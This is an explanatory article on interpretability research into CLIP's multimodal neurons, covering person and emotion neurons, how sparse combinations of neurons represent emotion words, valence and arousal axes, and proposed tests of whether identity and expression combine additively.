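
As a separate check on these labels, the researchers steered visualisations of the neurons towards faces. Different neurons produced different expressions, such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. The researchers also used the text encoder to search for matching phrases, repeatedly altering a phrase to increase its match with a single neuron. For the happiness neuron, one result included "love a smile like this". The published phrases support the labels, but they were hand-picked from a set of 28.

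One neuron responds to a broader category, which the researchers call "mental illness". It responds most strongly to words, including names for negative states ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely"), terms associated with treatment ("therapy", "disorder", "psychology") and insults such as "psycho". It responds less strongly to pictures of drugs and of sad or stressed faces.

Blind labelling confirmed this order. The images that activated the neuron most strongly all fell into categories of unhappy mental states, while many of those with negative activations showed sports, concerts, travel or pets. At low and medium activations, the neuron mostly responds to common negative feelings such as sadness. The label "mental illness" therefore fits only its strongest activations.

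Even a neuron with an accurate label detects only signs of an emotion. Goh and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, on the difficulty of inferring emotions from facial movements. People smile out of politeness and scowl in concentration. Printed words are even weaker evidence. A clinic's poster with the word "depression" on it contains the kind of cue the mental illness neuron responds to most strongly, even if everyone in the picture feels well.

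This gap is hard to close because of how CLIP is trained. A caption usually describes how someone looks or what the person who posted the picture wanted to say about it, and CLIP never receives a report of how the person in the picture felt. The neurons cover only some of the emotions that English has words for, and CLIP represents many of the others by combining several neurons.

### How many neurons have a clear meaning

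Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons by hand into about fifteen families, including one for people and one for emotions. The table lists some of the others.

| Family | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Regions | Place names, flags, buildings, clothing, local faces, the matching part of a world map |
| Religions | Symbols, buildings and texts of one religion |
| Personal traits | Signs of age or gender, moustaches |
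| Fictional worlds | Characters and ideas from one story, such as *Star Wars* |
| Colours | For yellow: the colour itself and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Counting | Several copies of the same person or thing |
| Typography | Strings of letters, such as "-ing", in different sizes and orientations |

They estimated the size of only one of these families, the region neurons. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5% of the layer, the five printed words that produced the highest activations were all geographical. This count leaves out neurons that respond to words associated with a region, such as "hockey" for Canada. Including them raised the estimate to about 4%, and a looser definition raised it to as much as 8%.

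To find out whether such neurons were typical, the researchers checked a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, each of them clear. One such neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%, or three neurons.

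The interval covers only the uncertainty from checking 50 neurons instead of all of them, and doesn't account for the possibility that other people would judge the same neurons differently. A neuron can also look clearer than it is if the images that activate it most share a theme and those that activate it less don't. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later had people compare neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, without telling them which they were rating. They found the neurons less interpretable, in CLIP and in two other vision transformers.

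Although the neurons resemble the brain's concept cells, Goh and colleagues avoided calling them concept neurons because the name might lead people to read too much into them. They also rejected "grandmother neuron", since a neuron that responds to Pence as well as Trump doesn't represent just one person. They preferred to compare the neurons to topic features in language models, which are active for many words on one subject. The comparison fits the Trump neuron because "Trump and his politics" describes its responses better than "Trump" does.

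In an opinion passage in Feucht and Bau's course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), Sheridan Feucht questions the comparison between CLIP and the brain. Feucht points out that CLIP has to extract high-level meanings from images to match them with captions, so finding such meanings inside it is less remarkable than it sounds. Feucht does find it surprising that some of these meanings are concentrated in single neurons, and adds that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 brain study, has since come to doubt that line of work.

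### How earlier layers build these neurons

A neuron that responds to both Trump's face and his name might be the sum of two simpler detectors. This is possible in a ResNet because each block of layers adds its output to a copy of its input, which a shortcut carries past the block, and then applies ReLU. A neuron after the last block is therefore the sum of the neuron in the same position before the block and whatever the block adds. If the first responded to Trump's name and the second to his face, the sum would respond to both.

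Researchers looked for neurons built this way in RN50, which has 2,048 neurons in its last layer. The clearest case was a neuron that combines the word "you" with bloody wounds. The shortcut carries the response to "you", and the last block adds a tiny response to wounds. On an image generated to activate the neuron, the shortcut supplied 99.66% of the total, and all the neuron's top images contained "you".

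In a neuron for hats, the shortcut again carries the response to the main subject, hats. The last block adds responses to trucks and swear words, which may explain why the neuron also responds to several rude words. Tracing its connections further back showed that detectors for domes raise its activation, while detectors for sombreros and boots lower it, so roundness seems to count as evidence for a cap.

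Most neurons change little in the last block. For about 86% of neurons, the shortcut supplied more than 90% of the total. This estimate comes from one generated image per neuron, and photographs might give a different figure. If it is roughly right, most neurons in the last layer already have their meaning before the final block, and any joining of a face with a name has to happen earlier. This work did not trace the Trump neuron back to separate detectors for his face and name, so the explanation remains a guess for that neuron.

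### Meaning or spelling

A neuron can respond to a printed word without responding to its meaning. Goh and colleagues found that the "-ing" neuron's activation depends roughly on how many letters must change to turn a string into "ing". They suspect that such neurons help CLIP with words it can't fully read.

Printed words that produced similar activations across the whole layer were sometimes related in meaning and sometimes only similar in spelling. The closest words to "Jesus" were "Christ", "God" and "Bible". The closest to "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", which merely looks similar, and "Pairs", an anagram of "Paris". Some neurons responded to the same idea in several languages, including one that responded to "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias". CLIP could also tell apart scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, which activated the neurons for the matching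 regions, but the researchers found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) later tested the image encoder as a whole, using it alone to match photographs with pictures of words, such as a playground with the printed word "playground". The image encoder did far better than chance, though not as well as the two encoders do together. CLIP could also retrieve nonsense strings that it had most likely never encountered in a natural image, so part of its ability to recognize text doesn't depend on meaning.

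*Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that, during training, models learned to match a picture of a printed caption with the same caption as typed text before they learned to match that picture with the photograph the caption describes. The paper suggests that the earlier ability may depend on spotting a particular word instead of understanding the sentence.

*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a 2022 study by Lemesle and colleagues, who found that CLIP's image encoder does not share representations between word meanings and pictures, and that a word's form outweighs its meaning. Both results could hold if some neurons respond to meaning and others to letters, as the 2021 study found in ResNets. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) found the same division in vision transformers.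 Some neurons responded to images of one subject, such as mallards, while others responded to the shapes of letters in pictures that had only printed text in common.

Models may be able to learn what printed words mean without captions. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) found relations of meaning among printed words in encoders trained without captions, after correcting for similar spelling. Earlier tests of DINOv2, another such encoder, had suggested otherwise, because the meaning of words laid over a photograph didn't affect its predictions.

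### Later studies of other CLIP models

The last layer of RN50 also has neurons for Trump, Buddha, hats and individual letters, much like the larger model OpenAI studied. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, labelled 512 of its 2,048 neurons automatically. For each neuron, they found the hundred or so images, out of a million, that activated it most, kept the 36 most similar to one another and asked GPT-4V, a model that answers questions about pictures, what they had in common. An earlier labelling program had described 168 of the 512 neurons only as "text". For many of these, the new method found the specific word that activated the neuron, or a source of the text, such as video games.

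Hoang and colleagues then tested each label on new pictures. A language model listed five related but different concepts, and an image generator made 50 pictures of the labelled concept and 50 of the alternatives. The score is the share of all pairs, one picture from each set, in which the picture of the labelled concept activates the neuron more strongly. A neuron that responded equally to both sets would score about 0.5. Neuron 11, labelled "nfl team merchandise", scored 0.984.

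The work on RN50's earlier layers had also examined a neuron numbered 11 and found that it responds to American football, but even more strongly to babies. If the two numberings match, the label is right about football but omits babies, which activate the neuron most strongly. The method makes this kind of error likely because keeping only the most similar images excludes a second subject. The test then compares football merchandise with things like tennis outfits, never with babies. A high score shows that a neuron distinguishes its subject from similar ones, but not that it has only one subject.

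In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) looked for multimodal neurons for colours, a simpler subject than people or emotions. They generated 495,000 pictures of colour names in mismatched colours, such as "green" in red letters on a blue background, and sorted the neurons of a CLIP ResNet by what activated them. They counted a neuron as multimodal only if it responded to a colour as a word, as the colour of the letters and as the background. Many neurons, especially in deep layers, responded to text, but fewer responded to a colour in all three forms. Those that did were in shallower layers than the person and emotion neurons, so earlier layers may be enough to link a word with a property as simple as colour.

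A neuron's label also doesn't fully describe its effect on CLIP's output. The attention pooling step after the last layer has several heads, and each applies its own weights to every neuron. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied this in RN50x16. When they replaced each neuron's contribution to the embedding with a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they used one direction for every combination of neuron and head, accuracy didn't fall. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. By the same logic, a person neuron could push the embedding in different directions depending on what else about the picture affects the heads.

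Vision transformers have abstract neurons too. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) studied neurons inside the MLPs of CLIP's vision transformers, using feature visualisation and the images that activated each neuron most. One neuron in layer 10 responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, which look nothing alike but share the theme of death. Another responded to disco balls, loudspeakers, record players and a performer on stage, which share the theme of music. Similar transformers trained on category labels instead of captions had no such neurons, so the neurons seem to come from the captions rather than the transformer design. But the images all came from ImageNet, and the study didn't test printed names or pictures of particular people, so it doesn't show that these transformers have person neurons.

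The Trump neuron also raised the question of how often separately trained networks develop the same neurons. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including RN50, and found matching neurons for features such as outlines, parts of objects and colours. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of matches changes with model size in several model families, including OpenCLIP, an open recreation of CLIP. It counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart across 50,000 images.

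The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many shared neurons, which would be a smaller fraction of the total. The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others remained less selective. This fits the observation that some neurons appear in every CLIP model and others in only a few. It doesn't show whether person neurons are among the shared ones, because an image generator made the 50,000 pictures from ImageNet's categories, none of which is an individual person.

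## How CLIP represents many emotions with few neurons

CLIP's emotion neurons cover only some of the feelings that English has words for, but combinations of these neurons could cover many more. Thirty neurons form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a small set could represent many emotion words if each word had its own combination.

Goh and colleagues looked for these combinations in their 2021 study. They used the words on the feeling wheel, a chart that Willcox published in 1982 to help people become more aware of their emotions. They started with sentences such as "I feel jealous", rather than photographs of jealous or bored people, and calculated which image neurons would make a picture match each sentence.

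### From a sentence to a weight for every neuron

CLIP's score for a picture and a sentence is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Only attention pooling lies between the last convolutional layer and the image embedding, so we can follow the score back to individual neurons.

Write *x*ᵢ for the activations at position *i* in the picture. In RN50x4, *x*ᵢ is a list of 2,560 numbers. Attention pooling gives each position a share of attention *A*ᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1, and computes the embedding

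*y* = *M*(*A*₁*x*₁ + *A*₂*x*₂ + …).

*M* is a matrix that stays fixed after training, so only the shares, which depend on the picture, keep this step from being linear. If the activations were the same at every position, the shares would make no difference, because they add up to 1. The embedding would then be *Mx*, plus a constant that is the same for every picture. (The same argument holds for each of the layer's attention heads.)

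The text encoder turns the sentence into a vector *t*, which has 640 numbers in this model. Leaving out the constant and the division by the vectors' lengths, the score is

*y* · *t* = (*Mx*) · *t* = *x* · (*M*ᵀ*t*),

where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns swapped. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in *x* when *t* is fixed and linear in *t* when *x* is fixed. For a given sentence, *M*ᵀ*t* is a list of 2,560 weights, one for each neuron. Multiplying every neuron's activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the sentence's score. A neuron with a positive weight for "I feel jealous" makes a picture match the sentence better when it is active, and a neuron with a negative weight makes it match worse.

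Dividing by the length of the sentence's vector only rescales the sentence's weights. Dividing by the length of the image's vector can change which picture fits a sentence best, but not which sentence fits a picture best.

Real pictures show different things in different places, so the activations are never the same everywhere. Goh and colleagues called their approximation "somewhat extreme" but kept it because the same bilinear form appears in many other contrastive models and in transformers. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's post announcing the study, went further and described the concepts in CLIP's neurons as almost linear, forming a simple algebra.

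Bu and Gandelsman later measured part of the error. The approximation implies that each neuron always pushes the embedding in the same direction. Imposing this on RN50x16 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Allowing two directions per neuron reduced the loss to 1.7 points, and four reduced it to 0.7. In the larger RN50x64, a single direction lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The approximation is therefore fairly good for classifying objects. But the test was lenient, because it let attention affect the size of each neuron's push, whereas the 2021 approximation fixes both size and direction.

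### Picking out a few neurons for each word

A list of 2,560 weights is too long to read, and most of the weights are not zero. Goh and colleagues used sparse logistic regression to shorten the list. They put each emotion word into three sentences: "i am feeling {emotion}", "Me feeling {emotion} on my face" and "a photo of me with a {emotion} expression on my face". Each sentence gave one list of weights, which they labelled with its emotion word. They trained a linear classifier to predict the word from the list, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's coefficients to zero. The neurons with nonzero coefficients for "jealous" make up that word's sparse code.

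The regression finds the neurons that distinguish "jealous" from the other words on the wheel, which may not be the ones that contribute most to its score. If every emotion word relied heavily on a neuron for human faces, the regression would drop that neuron because it wouldn't help tell the words apart. A different list of words could therefore give a different code for "jealous". The penalty also tends to keep only one of several neurons whose weights rise and fall together. With three sentences per word and 2,560 neurons, many small sets of neurons could probably separate the words equally well.

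The researchers then edited the codes by hand, removing neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of neighbouring letters or words). This makes the codes easier to read but may remove information CLIP uses. Pictures on the internet often contain printed words, and a neuron that responds to letters in "jealous" could help CLIP match a picture of that word with a caption that contains it.

### The emotion sums

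Nick Cammarata, who discovered that complex emotions could be broken down into simpler ones, and his colleagues published sums such as these:

| Emotion word | Neurons in its sum |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shock |

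Many of the neurons CLIP uses to represent emotions mainly respond to something else. A neuron for jail contributes to "persecuted", and one for pornography contributes to arousal. "Powerful" uses a neuron for lightning, "creative" uses one for painting, and "let down" uses one for destruction. The mental illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and Goh and colleagues think it helps CLIP distinguish healthy from unhealthy versions of an emotion.

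The sums also suggest what CLIP has learned about how people use these words. A shock can be pleasant or unpleasant, but the celebration neuron makes "surprised" fit pleasant shocks better. The minus sign in the sum for "intimate" means that signs of illness lower a picture's score, even if the picture shows someone comforting a sick partner. Goh and colleagues acknowledged in OpenAI's announcement that this view of intimacy is reductive.

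The following example uses invented weights and activations to show what the plus signs mean. Suppose "I feel jealous" has a weight of 2 for the success neuron and 3 for the grumpy neuron, "I feel bored" has 2 for relaxed and 3 for grumpy, and "I feel proud" has 3 for success and −3 for grumpy.

| Picture | Success | Grumpy | Relaxed | Score for "jealous" | Score for "bored" | Score for "proud" |
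|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scowling runner-up beside the winner's trophy | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Scowling teenager on a sofa | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| Beaming winner with a trophy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 18 |

The runner-up's score for "jealous" is 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. The grumpy neuron adds 6 to both "jealous" and "bored", so the difference between their scores comes only from the success and relaxed neurons.

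The beaming winner gets the same score for "jealous" as the runner-up, despite not looking grumpy. A sum can't require both parts to be present, because more of one makes up for less of the other. If a user offered CLIP only "jealous" and "bored", it would label the winner jealous. Adding "proud" corrects the mistake, since the winner scores 18 for it and the runner-up only 3. CLIP can therefore pick out a combination with purely additive scores, but only if other labels fit better when just one part is present.

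### A test on a blank image

Because the derivation relies on approximations, Goh and colleagues tested every sum they showed. They ran CLIP on a blank image and raised the activation of the neuron that contributed most to the sum. Each time, the score for the emotion word went up.

This is causal evidence, since changing the neuron changed the score, but it comes from the easiest case. A blank image looks nearly the same at every position, which is when the approximation works best. The test covered only one neuron in each sum, so it didn't confirm the second part of "success + grumpy" or the minus sign in "intimate". A higher score for one word also doesn't show that the neuron favours that word over others. In the example above, raising the grumpy neuron increases the scores for "jealous" and "bored" by the same amount.

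A stronger test would raise the activations of both neurons on photographs of people with neutral expressions and rank all the words on the wheel by how much their scores increase. If CLIP represents "jealous" as the sum of the success and grumpy neurons, the word should rank near the top when both are raised and lower when only one is.

### What a sum for a word leaves open

The sums describe which neurons CLIP relies on when it compares a picture with the word "jealous". The calculation used no photographs of jealous people, so the sums don't show how those neurons respond when someone in the picture looks jealous. Such a photograph might activate the success and grumpy neurons, or it might activate neither and match the word through neurons that the regression left out.

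The sums also can't show whether the neurons' responses add up. The score is a weighted sum of activations, so its interaction (the part that separate contributions can't explain) is the same weighted sum of the neurons' interactions. If a smile reduced the success neuron's response to a trophy, for example, the score for "jealous" would change, but the weights would stay the same. The researchers assumed a linear form for the last step of the network, so the plus sign between "success" and "grumpy" would be there even if the two neurons interfered with each other whenever a picture contained both subjects.

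To study that, researchers need pictures that mix emotions, and psychologists have already produced some. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Dimensional and Categorical Emotion Recognition in-the-wild* (2019) lists 15 compound expressions that Du and Martinez defined, including "happily surprised", "sadly angry" and "fearfully disgusted". The 2021 study did not test its sums on such pictures.

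### Hand-picked sums and strange components

The published sums are examples, and the study doesn't report what share of the words on the wheel had a readable sum or how accurately the regression distinguished the words. How convincing a sum sounds also depends on the names people chose for the neurons. "Success + grumpy" sounds like a good definition of jealousy partly because someone named one neuron "success" after looking at its images. A fairer test would ask people to match the sums to the words without being told which go together.

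A study of text published the same year shows how much the quality of such sums can vary. *Enhancing Cognitive Models of Emotions with Representation Learning* (2021) approximated the vectors for 24 complex emotions, each with a weighted sum of the vectors for two basic emotions, and reported the cosine similarity between every emotion and its sum. Some of the results were:

| Complex emotion | Best sum of two basic emotions | Cosine similarity |
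|---|---|---|
| Furious | 90% angry, 10% trusting | 0.98 |
| Excited | 50% anticipating, 50% joyful | 0.95 |
| Annoyed | 90% angry, 10% anticipating | 0.80 |
| Confident | 50% anticipating, 50% trusting | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 60% sad, 40% disgusted | 0.17 |
| Embarrassed | 50% disgusted, 50% angry | 0.13 |
| Guilty | 10% trusting, 90% sad | 0.07 |

Publishing only the result for "excited" would make the method look excellent. But the sum for "ashamed" also sounds plausible, and it is almost at right angles to the word's actual vector, so a sum that sounds right can still fit badly. A high similarity can also mislead. "Furious" is probably close to "angry" alone, and the 10% of trust adds little. These vectors come from a different model, so they don't measure how well CLIP's sums fit.

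Some concepts in CLIP do not seem to be combinations of simpler neurons. OpenAI reported that San Francisco has no neuron of its own and did not seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city" either. The researchers suspected that CLIP represents it with a direction in activation space or something more complicated.

Bu and Gandelsman did the reverse, describing neurons as sums of words, and also had mixed results. They approximated each neuron's effect on the embedding with up to 64 common English words. For the butterfly neuron, the largest terms were "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". For a neuron whose top images showed routers, the largest terms were "kobe", minus "alfa" and "redmond", which gave no hint of routers.

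Some of CLIP's emotion sums contain strange or offensive parts. "Confident" draws on a neuron for overweight people, "pressured" on one for Asian culture and "accepted" on one for LGBT symbols. Goh and colleagues took these as signs that CLIP uses spurious correlations to match pictures with emotion words. If the approximation holds, a photograph of an overweight person gets a higher score for "confident" than an otherwise identical photograph of someone who isn't overweight, whatever their expression. "Embarrassed" draws on a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, perhaps because captions often describe pictures from that time as embarrassing.

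Nobody would have guessed these components in advance, so they are unlikely to be wishful thinking. They could still be accidents of the regression, which learned each word from only three sentences. To help settle this, one could raise the overweight neuron's activation on ordinary photographs and compare the change for "confident" with the change for other words.

### A map of emotions

Goh and colleagues also looked for patterns across all the emotion words at once, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates each word's list of weights as a sum of a few shared lists, called factors:

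weights for a word ≈ *h*₁*f*₁ + *h*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shared factors, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the amounts of each used for the word. None of these numbers can be negative, so the factors can't cancel each other out. The researchers drew an atlas with a cell for every word and coloured each cell by the word's amounts of the factors. The atlas resembled the feeling wheels that psychologists make by hand.

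With two factors, the atlas roughly reproduced valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), which many psychologists use to describe moods. With seven, it nearly reproduced a standard division into happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, but it had a group related to affection in place of "disgusted". This group included "valued", "loving", "lonely" and "insignificant". Being valued and being insignificant are close to opposites, so this factor seems to represent a subject, how much other people care about someone, more than a feeling.

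The atlas is weaker evidence about image neurons than it may appear, because each list of weights is the sentence's embedding multiplied by the same fixed matrix. If the text encoder places "happy" close to "joyful" and far from "sad", the lists of weights will tend to show the same pattern regardless of what the individual neurons respond to.

Later work found this pattern in the text encoder alone. In *Barycentric Guidance*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) embedded sentences such as "a portrait photo of a happy face" with CLIP ViT-L/14 and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the embeddings varied most. These directions largely matched valence and arousal, although the researchers sometimes had to rotate or mirror the plot. The result also held for three other templates, one of which was just the emotion word, and for a large OpenCLIP model.

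It largely failed for two text encoders from outside the CLIP family, T5 and the one in Qwen2.5-VL, which often placed opposite emotions side by side. So not every text encoder arranges emotions the way CLIP does. CLIP's arrangement may come partly from learning to match captions with pictures, but CLIP also learns to compress each caption into one vector for comparison, which could matter just as much.

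Tests that use only images show that CLIP's image encoder represents valence and arousal too. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) averaged the embeddings of about 50 images for each of nine categories, eight emotions and a neutral one, and used the direction along which the nine averages varied most as a valence axis. Projecting 11,811 other images onto this axis gave scores that correlated with human valence ratings at 0.636, compared with at most 0.112 for random directions and 0.81 for a model trained on the ratings. The same method gave results at or near chance for categories such as kinds of object, so it doesn't work for concepts in general.

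*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports even higher correlations on OASIS, another set of rated photographs. With axes built from just nine images, the correlations were 0.869 for valence and 0.803 for arousal, slightly better than those of a regression trained on the ratings themselves. The two axes were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.013. This is not very surprising, because two random directions in a space with several hundred dimensions usually have a cosine of only a few hundredths.

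Faces and words aren't necessary for this. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, collected ratings for 1,544 photographs of rooms, streets and other built spaces, leaving out any with people or text. About 120 Japanese adults rated each photograph for how it made them feel. From CLIP's embeddings, a regression could explain 86.5% of the variation in valence and 80.7% of the variation in arousal on photographs it hadn't been trained on. Valence was also more coherently organised than arousal in the embedding space. (Language models that work only with text have valence and arousal directions as well, according to *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026).)

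Together, these results make the two-factor version of the atlas credible for images as well as words. They don't give the same support to individual sums, such as the claim that CLIP builds jealousy from success and grumpiness. Two axes can hardly separate even anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

### Recognising objects with three neurons per category

Goh and colleagues applied the same idea to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a sparse linear classifier on CLIP's neurons to recognise the categories, using only about three neurons per category on average. The correct category was among the classifier's five best guesses for 56.4% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses.

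Accuracy is limited because three neurons leave out a lot of what CLIP has extracted from the picture, not because there are too few combinations. A layer of 2,560 neurons contains about 2.8 billion triples. When Radford and colleagues trained an unrestricted linear classifier on the features of RN50x4, its first guess was correct 78.2% of the time, which is a much harder standard than having the answer among five guesses.

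Many ImageNet categories shared neurons. A neuron for birds counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and storks, and one for dogs for huskies, cocker spaniels and border collies. These groups resemble the hierarchy of WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its categories, although nobody had given it to CLIP. Other groups were less conventional, such as one for things found in or near water.

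The five-guess score is higher than it would be if the classifier had to separate similar categories that share a neuron. For example, the string instrument neuron supported six categories: acoustic guitar, electric guitar, violin, cello, banjo and plectrum. If a classifier could only narrow a picture down to these six, five random guesses from among them would include the right one five times out of six. A score of 56.4% therefore doesn't mean that three neurons can usually tell a violin from a cello.

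Even so, this is stronger evidence than the emotion sums, because the researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on real photographs. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for the emotion sums, such as how often "success + grumpy" picks out photographs that people would call jealous.

### Arithmetic with pictures of words

The third case concerns the neurons' activations instead of the weights that read them. Researchers who study word vectors have a well-known example of concepts adding up: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Goh and colleagues tried this with CLIP's image encoder by printing each word as a picture and recording the activations of the last convolutional layer. They found that

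*V*(king) − *V*(man) + *V*(woman) = *V*(queen)

worked in some cases. Here *V* is the list of activations for a picture of the word, minus the average over many printed words.

This is the interaction test from the table of Ana and Ben, with rank and gender in place of person and expression. Moving *V*(queen) to the other side gives

*V*(king) − *V*(man) − *V*(queen) + *V*(woman) = 0,

so if the equation held exactly, every neuron would have an interaction of zero. Being royal would change each neuron's activation by the same amount for a man as for a woman. In practice, researchers usually ask only whether "queen" is the closest word to the result, which can be true even when many neurons have sizeable interactions.

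Subtracting the average doesn't affect whether the equation holds exactly, because the average cancels out. But it greatly affects searches for the closest word, because without it almost any two printed words have a high cosine similarity. For example, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98 before subtraction. After subtraction, "Muslims" was still the closest word to "Terrorist" that didn't contain "terror", with a similarity of 0.52, which is a sign of prejudice in the training data.

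The arithmetic also required the researchers to ignore neurons that respond to spelling, such as the "-ing" neuron. "King" ends in "ing" and the other three words don't, so that neuron has a large interaction unrelated to royalty or gender. Leaving it out is reasonable for a study of meaning, but the result applies only to the remaining neurons, and CLIP's embedding depends on all its neurons. Goh and colleagues also didn't report how often the arithmetic succeeded. Each picture in the test contained a single word, so "royal" and "woman" were combined in the meaning of "queen" and never appeared separately in the same image.

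## What neurons do when one image mixes two concepts

OpenAI's researchers compared the Trump neuron's responses to eleven public figures, each giving a speech at a microphone. They changed only the person and kept the scene roughly the same. Varying the expression as well would show whether a neuron's response to a particular person looking happy or angry can be predicted from its separate responses to the person and the expression.

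### A grid of people and expressions

For a full test, a researcher could choose ten people and six expressions and collect several photographs of each of the 60 pairings. Some of the people should have their own neuron, as Trump does, and others should not. For each person neuron and emotion neuron, the researcher would then break every activation down as

activation = constant + person + expression + interaction + noise.

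The constant is the neuron's average over all the photographs. A person's part is the average for that person minus the constant, and an expression's part is calculated the same way. The interaction is what remains of a pairing's average after subtracting the constant and both parts. Noise is the variation among photographs of the same pairing. If every pairing has the same number of photographs, the neuron's variance splits exactly into shares for person, expression, interaction and noise. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance.

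In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, the additive neuron had averages of 5, 3, 2 and 0. The person accounts for 69% of the variance among these four numbers, the expression for 31%, and the interaction for none. Changing the entry for happy Ana from 5 to 9 raises the interaction's share to only 9%, even though 4 of that entry's 9 units come from the combination. The interaction's share can therefore be small even when it has a large effect on one pairing. This matters most for person neurons, which should respond strongly to one person in the grid and weakly to everyone else.

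A more direct check is to predict the neuron's average activation for happy Ana without using any photographs of her happy. The researcher uses the other three averages, starting with the 3 for sad Ana and adding the 2 by which happiness raises the activation for Ben. The estimate of 5 is right for the additive neuron and 4 too low for the other one. With ten people, the researcher could average the effect of happiness over the other nine. The error has to be compared with the noise. An error of 4 is unremarkable if the neuron's activations for two photographs of happy Ana typically differ by that much.

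No one appears to have published this test for CLIP's person and emotion neurons. The nearest CLIP result comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which used pictures of a single cartoon character, Mery, to find the direction in a CLIP vision transformer that separates each of six emotions from a neutral face. It used 512 images to find the directions and 128 to test them. Accuracy ranged from 60.9% for disgust to 74.2% for happiness, and guessing would presumably give about 50%. These figures are for the best of the model's 12 layers, so they may be slightly inflated. Because the images were all of Mery, the results don't establish whether the happiness direction works for anyone else.

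### What else differs between the photographs

Photographs from the internet would make a poor grid. Public figures usually smile for the camera, so pictures of them looking sad are rarer and may come from unusual occasions such as funerals. A neuron that responds to funerals would seem to respond to sadness. If only some of the people had been photographed at funerals, the same neuron would seem to show an interaction between person and emotion. Unequal numbers of photographs also make the shares of variance overlap, so there is no unique way to split them. A person's name on a banner or in a caption could also activate a person neuron by itself.

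Hair is a less obvious problem. *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) plotted CLIP's image embeddings for 30 people. When each person had the same hairstyle in every picture, their pictures formed a compact cluster. When hairstyles varied, pictures of the same person were farther apart, and pictures of different people with similar hair sometimes clustered together. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so the distances in them are only a rough guide. Still, a researcher who collects smiling pictures of someone from one year and serious ones from another could easily mistake the effect of a haircut for an effect of expression.

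Drawn faces avoid most of these problems. *A Computational Model of the Development of Separate Representations*, a 2011 study of a model of the primate visual system, combined 40 identities with 40 expressions to make 1,600 cartoon faces. The nose and eyes determined the identity, while the mouth and eyebrows determined the expression. The set is perfectly balanced, but it makes additivity easy because no feature depends on both identity and expression. A real smile also narrows the eyes and lifts the cheeks, by amounts that vary from person to person.

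Other interactions come from the arithmetic inside the network. ReLU can create one by cutting off negative totals, as the first section showed. A neuron's activation may also level off, so a further clue might hardly raise it once the evidence for Trump is overwhelming. Scaling embeddings to length 1 has a similar effect. Suppose the parts for Ana and for happiness are equally long and at right angles. After scaling, a picture with only one of these parts scores 1 for it, while a picture with both scores about 0.71 for each. The scores fall even though the two parts added exactly before scaling, so a fair test has to record the values from before scaling too.

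### Identity and expression in face-recognition networks

Psychologists have long debated whether the brain processes a face's identity and expression separately, and some have studied networks trained to recognise faces for evidence. These networks have no neurons for written names or political slogans, but researchers have tested them on sets of images that show each person with each expression.

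Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, came closest to the full test. They studied VGG-Face, which had learned to identify 2,622 people from more than two million pictures. They ran 624 photographs through it, one for each pairing of 104 people with six expressions, and carried out a two-way analysis of variance on every unit in the last convolutional layer. They were looking for units that responded to expression (with a *p*-value of at most 0.01) but not detectably to identity. They found 1,259 among 100,352 units, or 1.25%. (The total counts each position in the image separately.)

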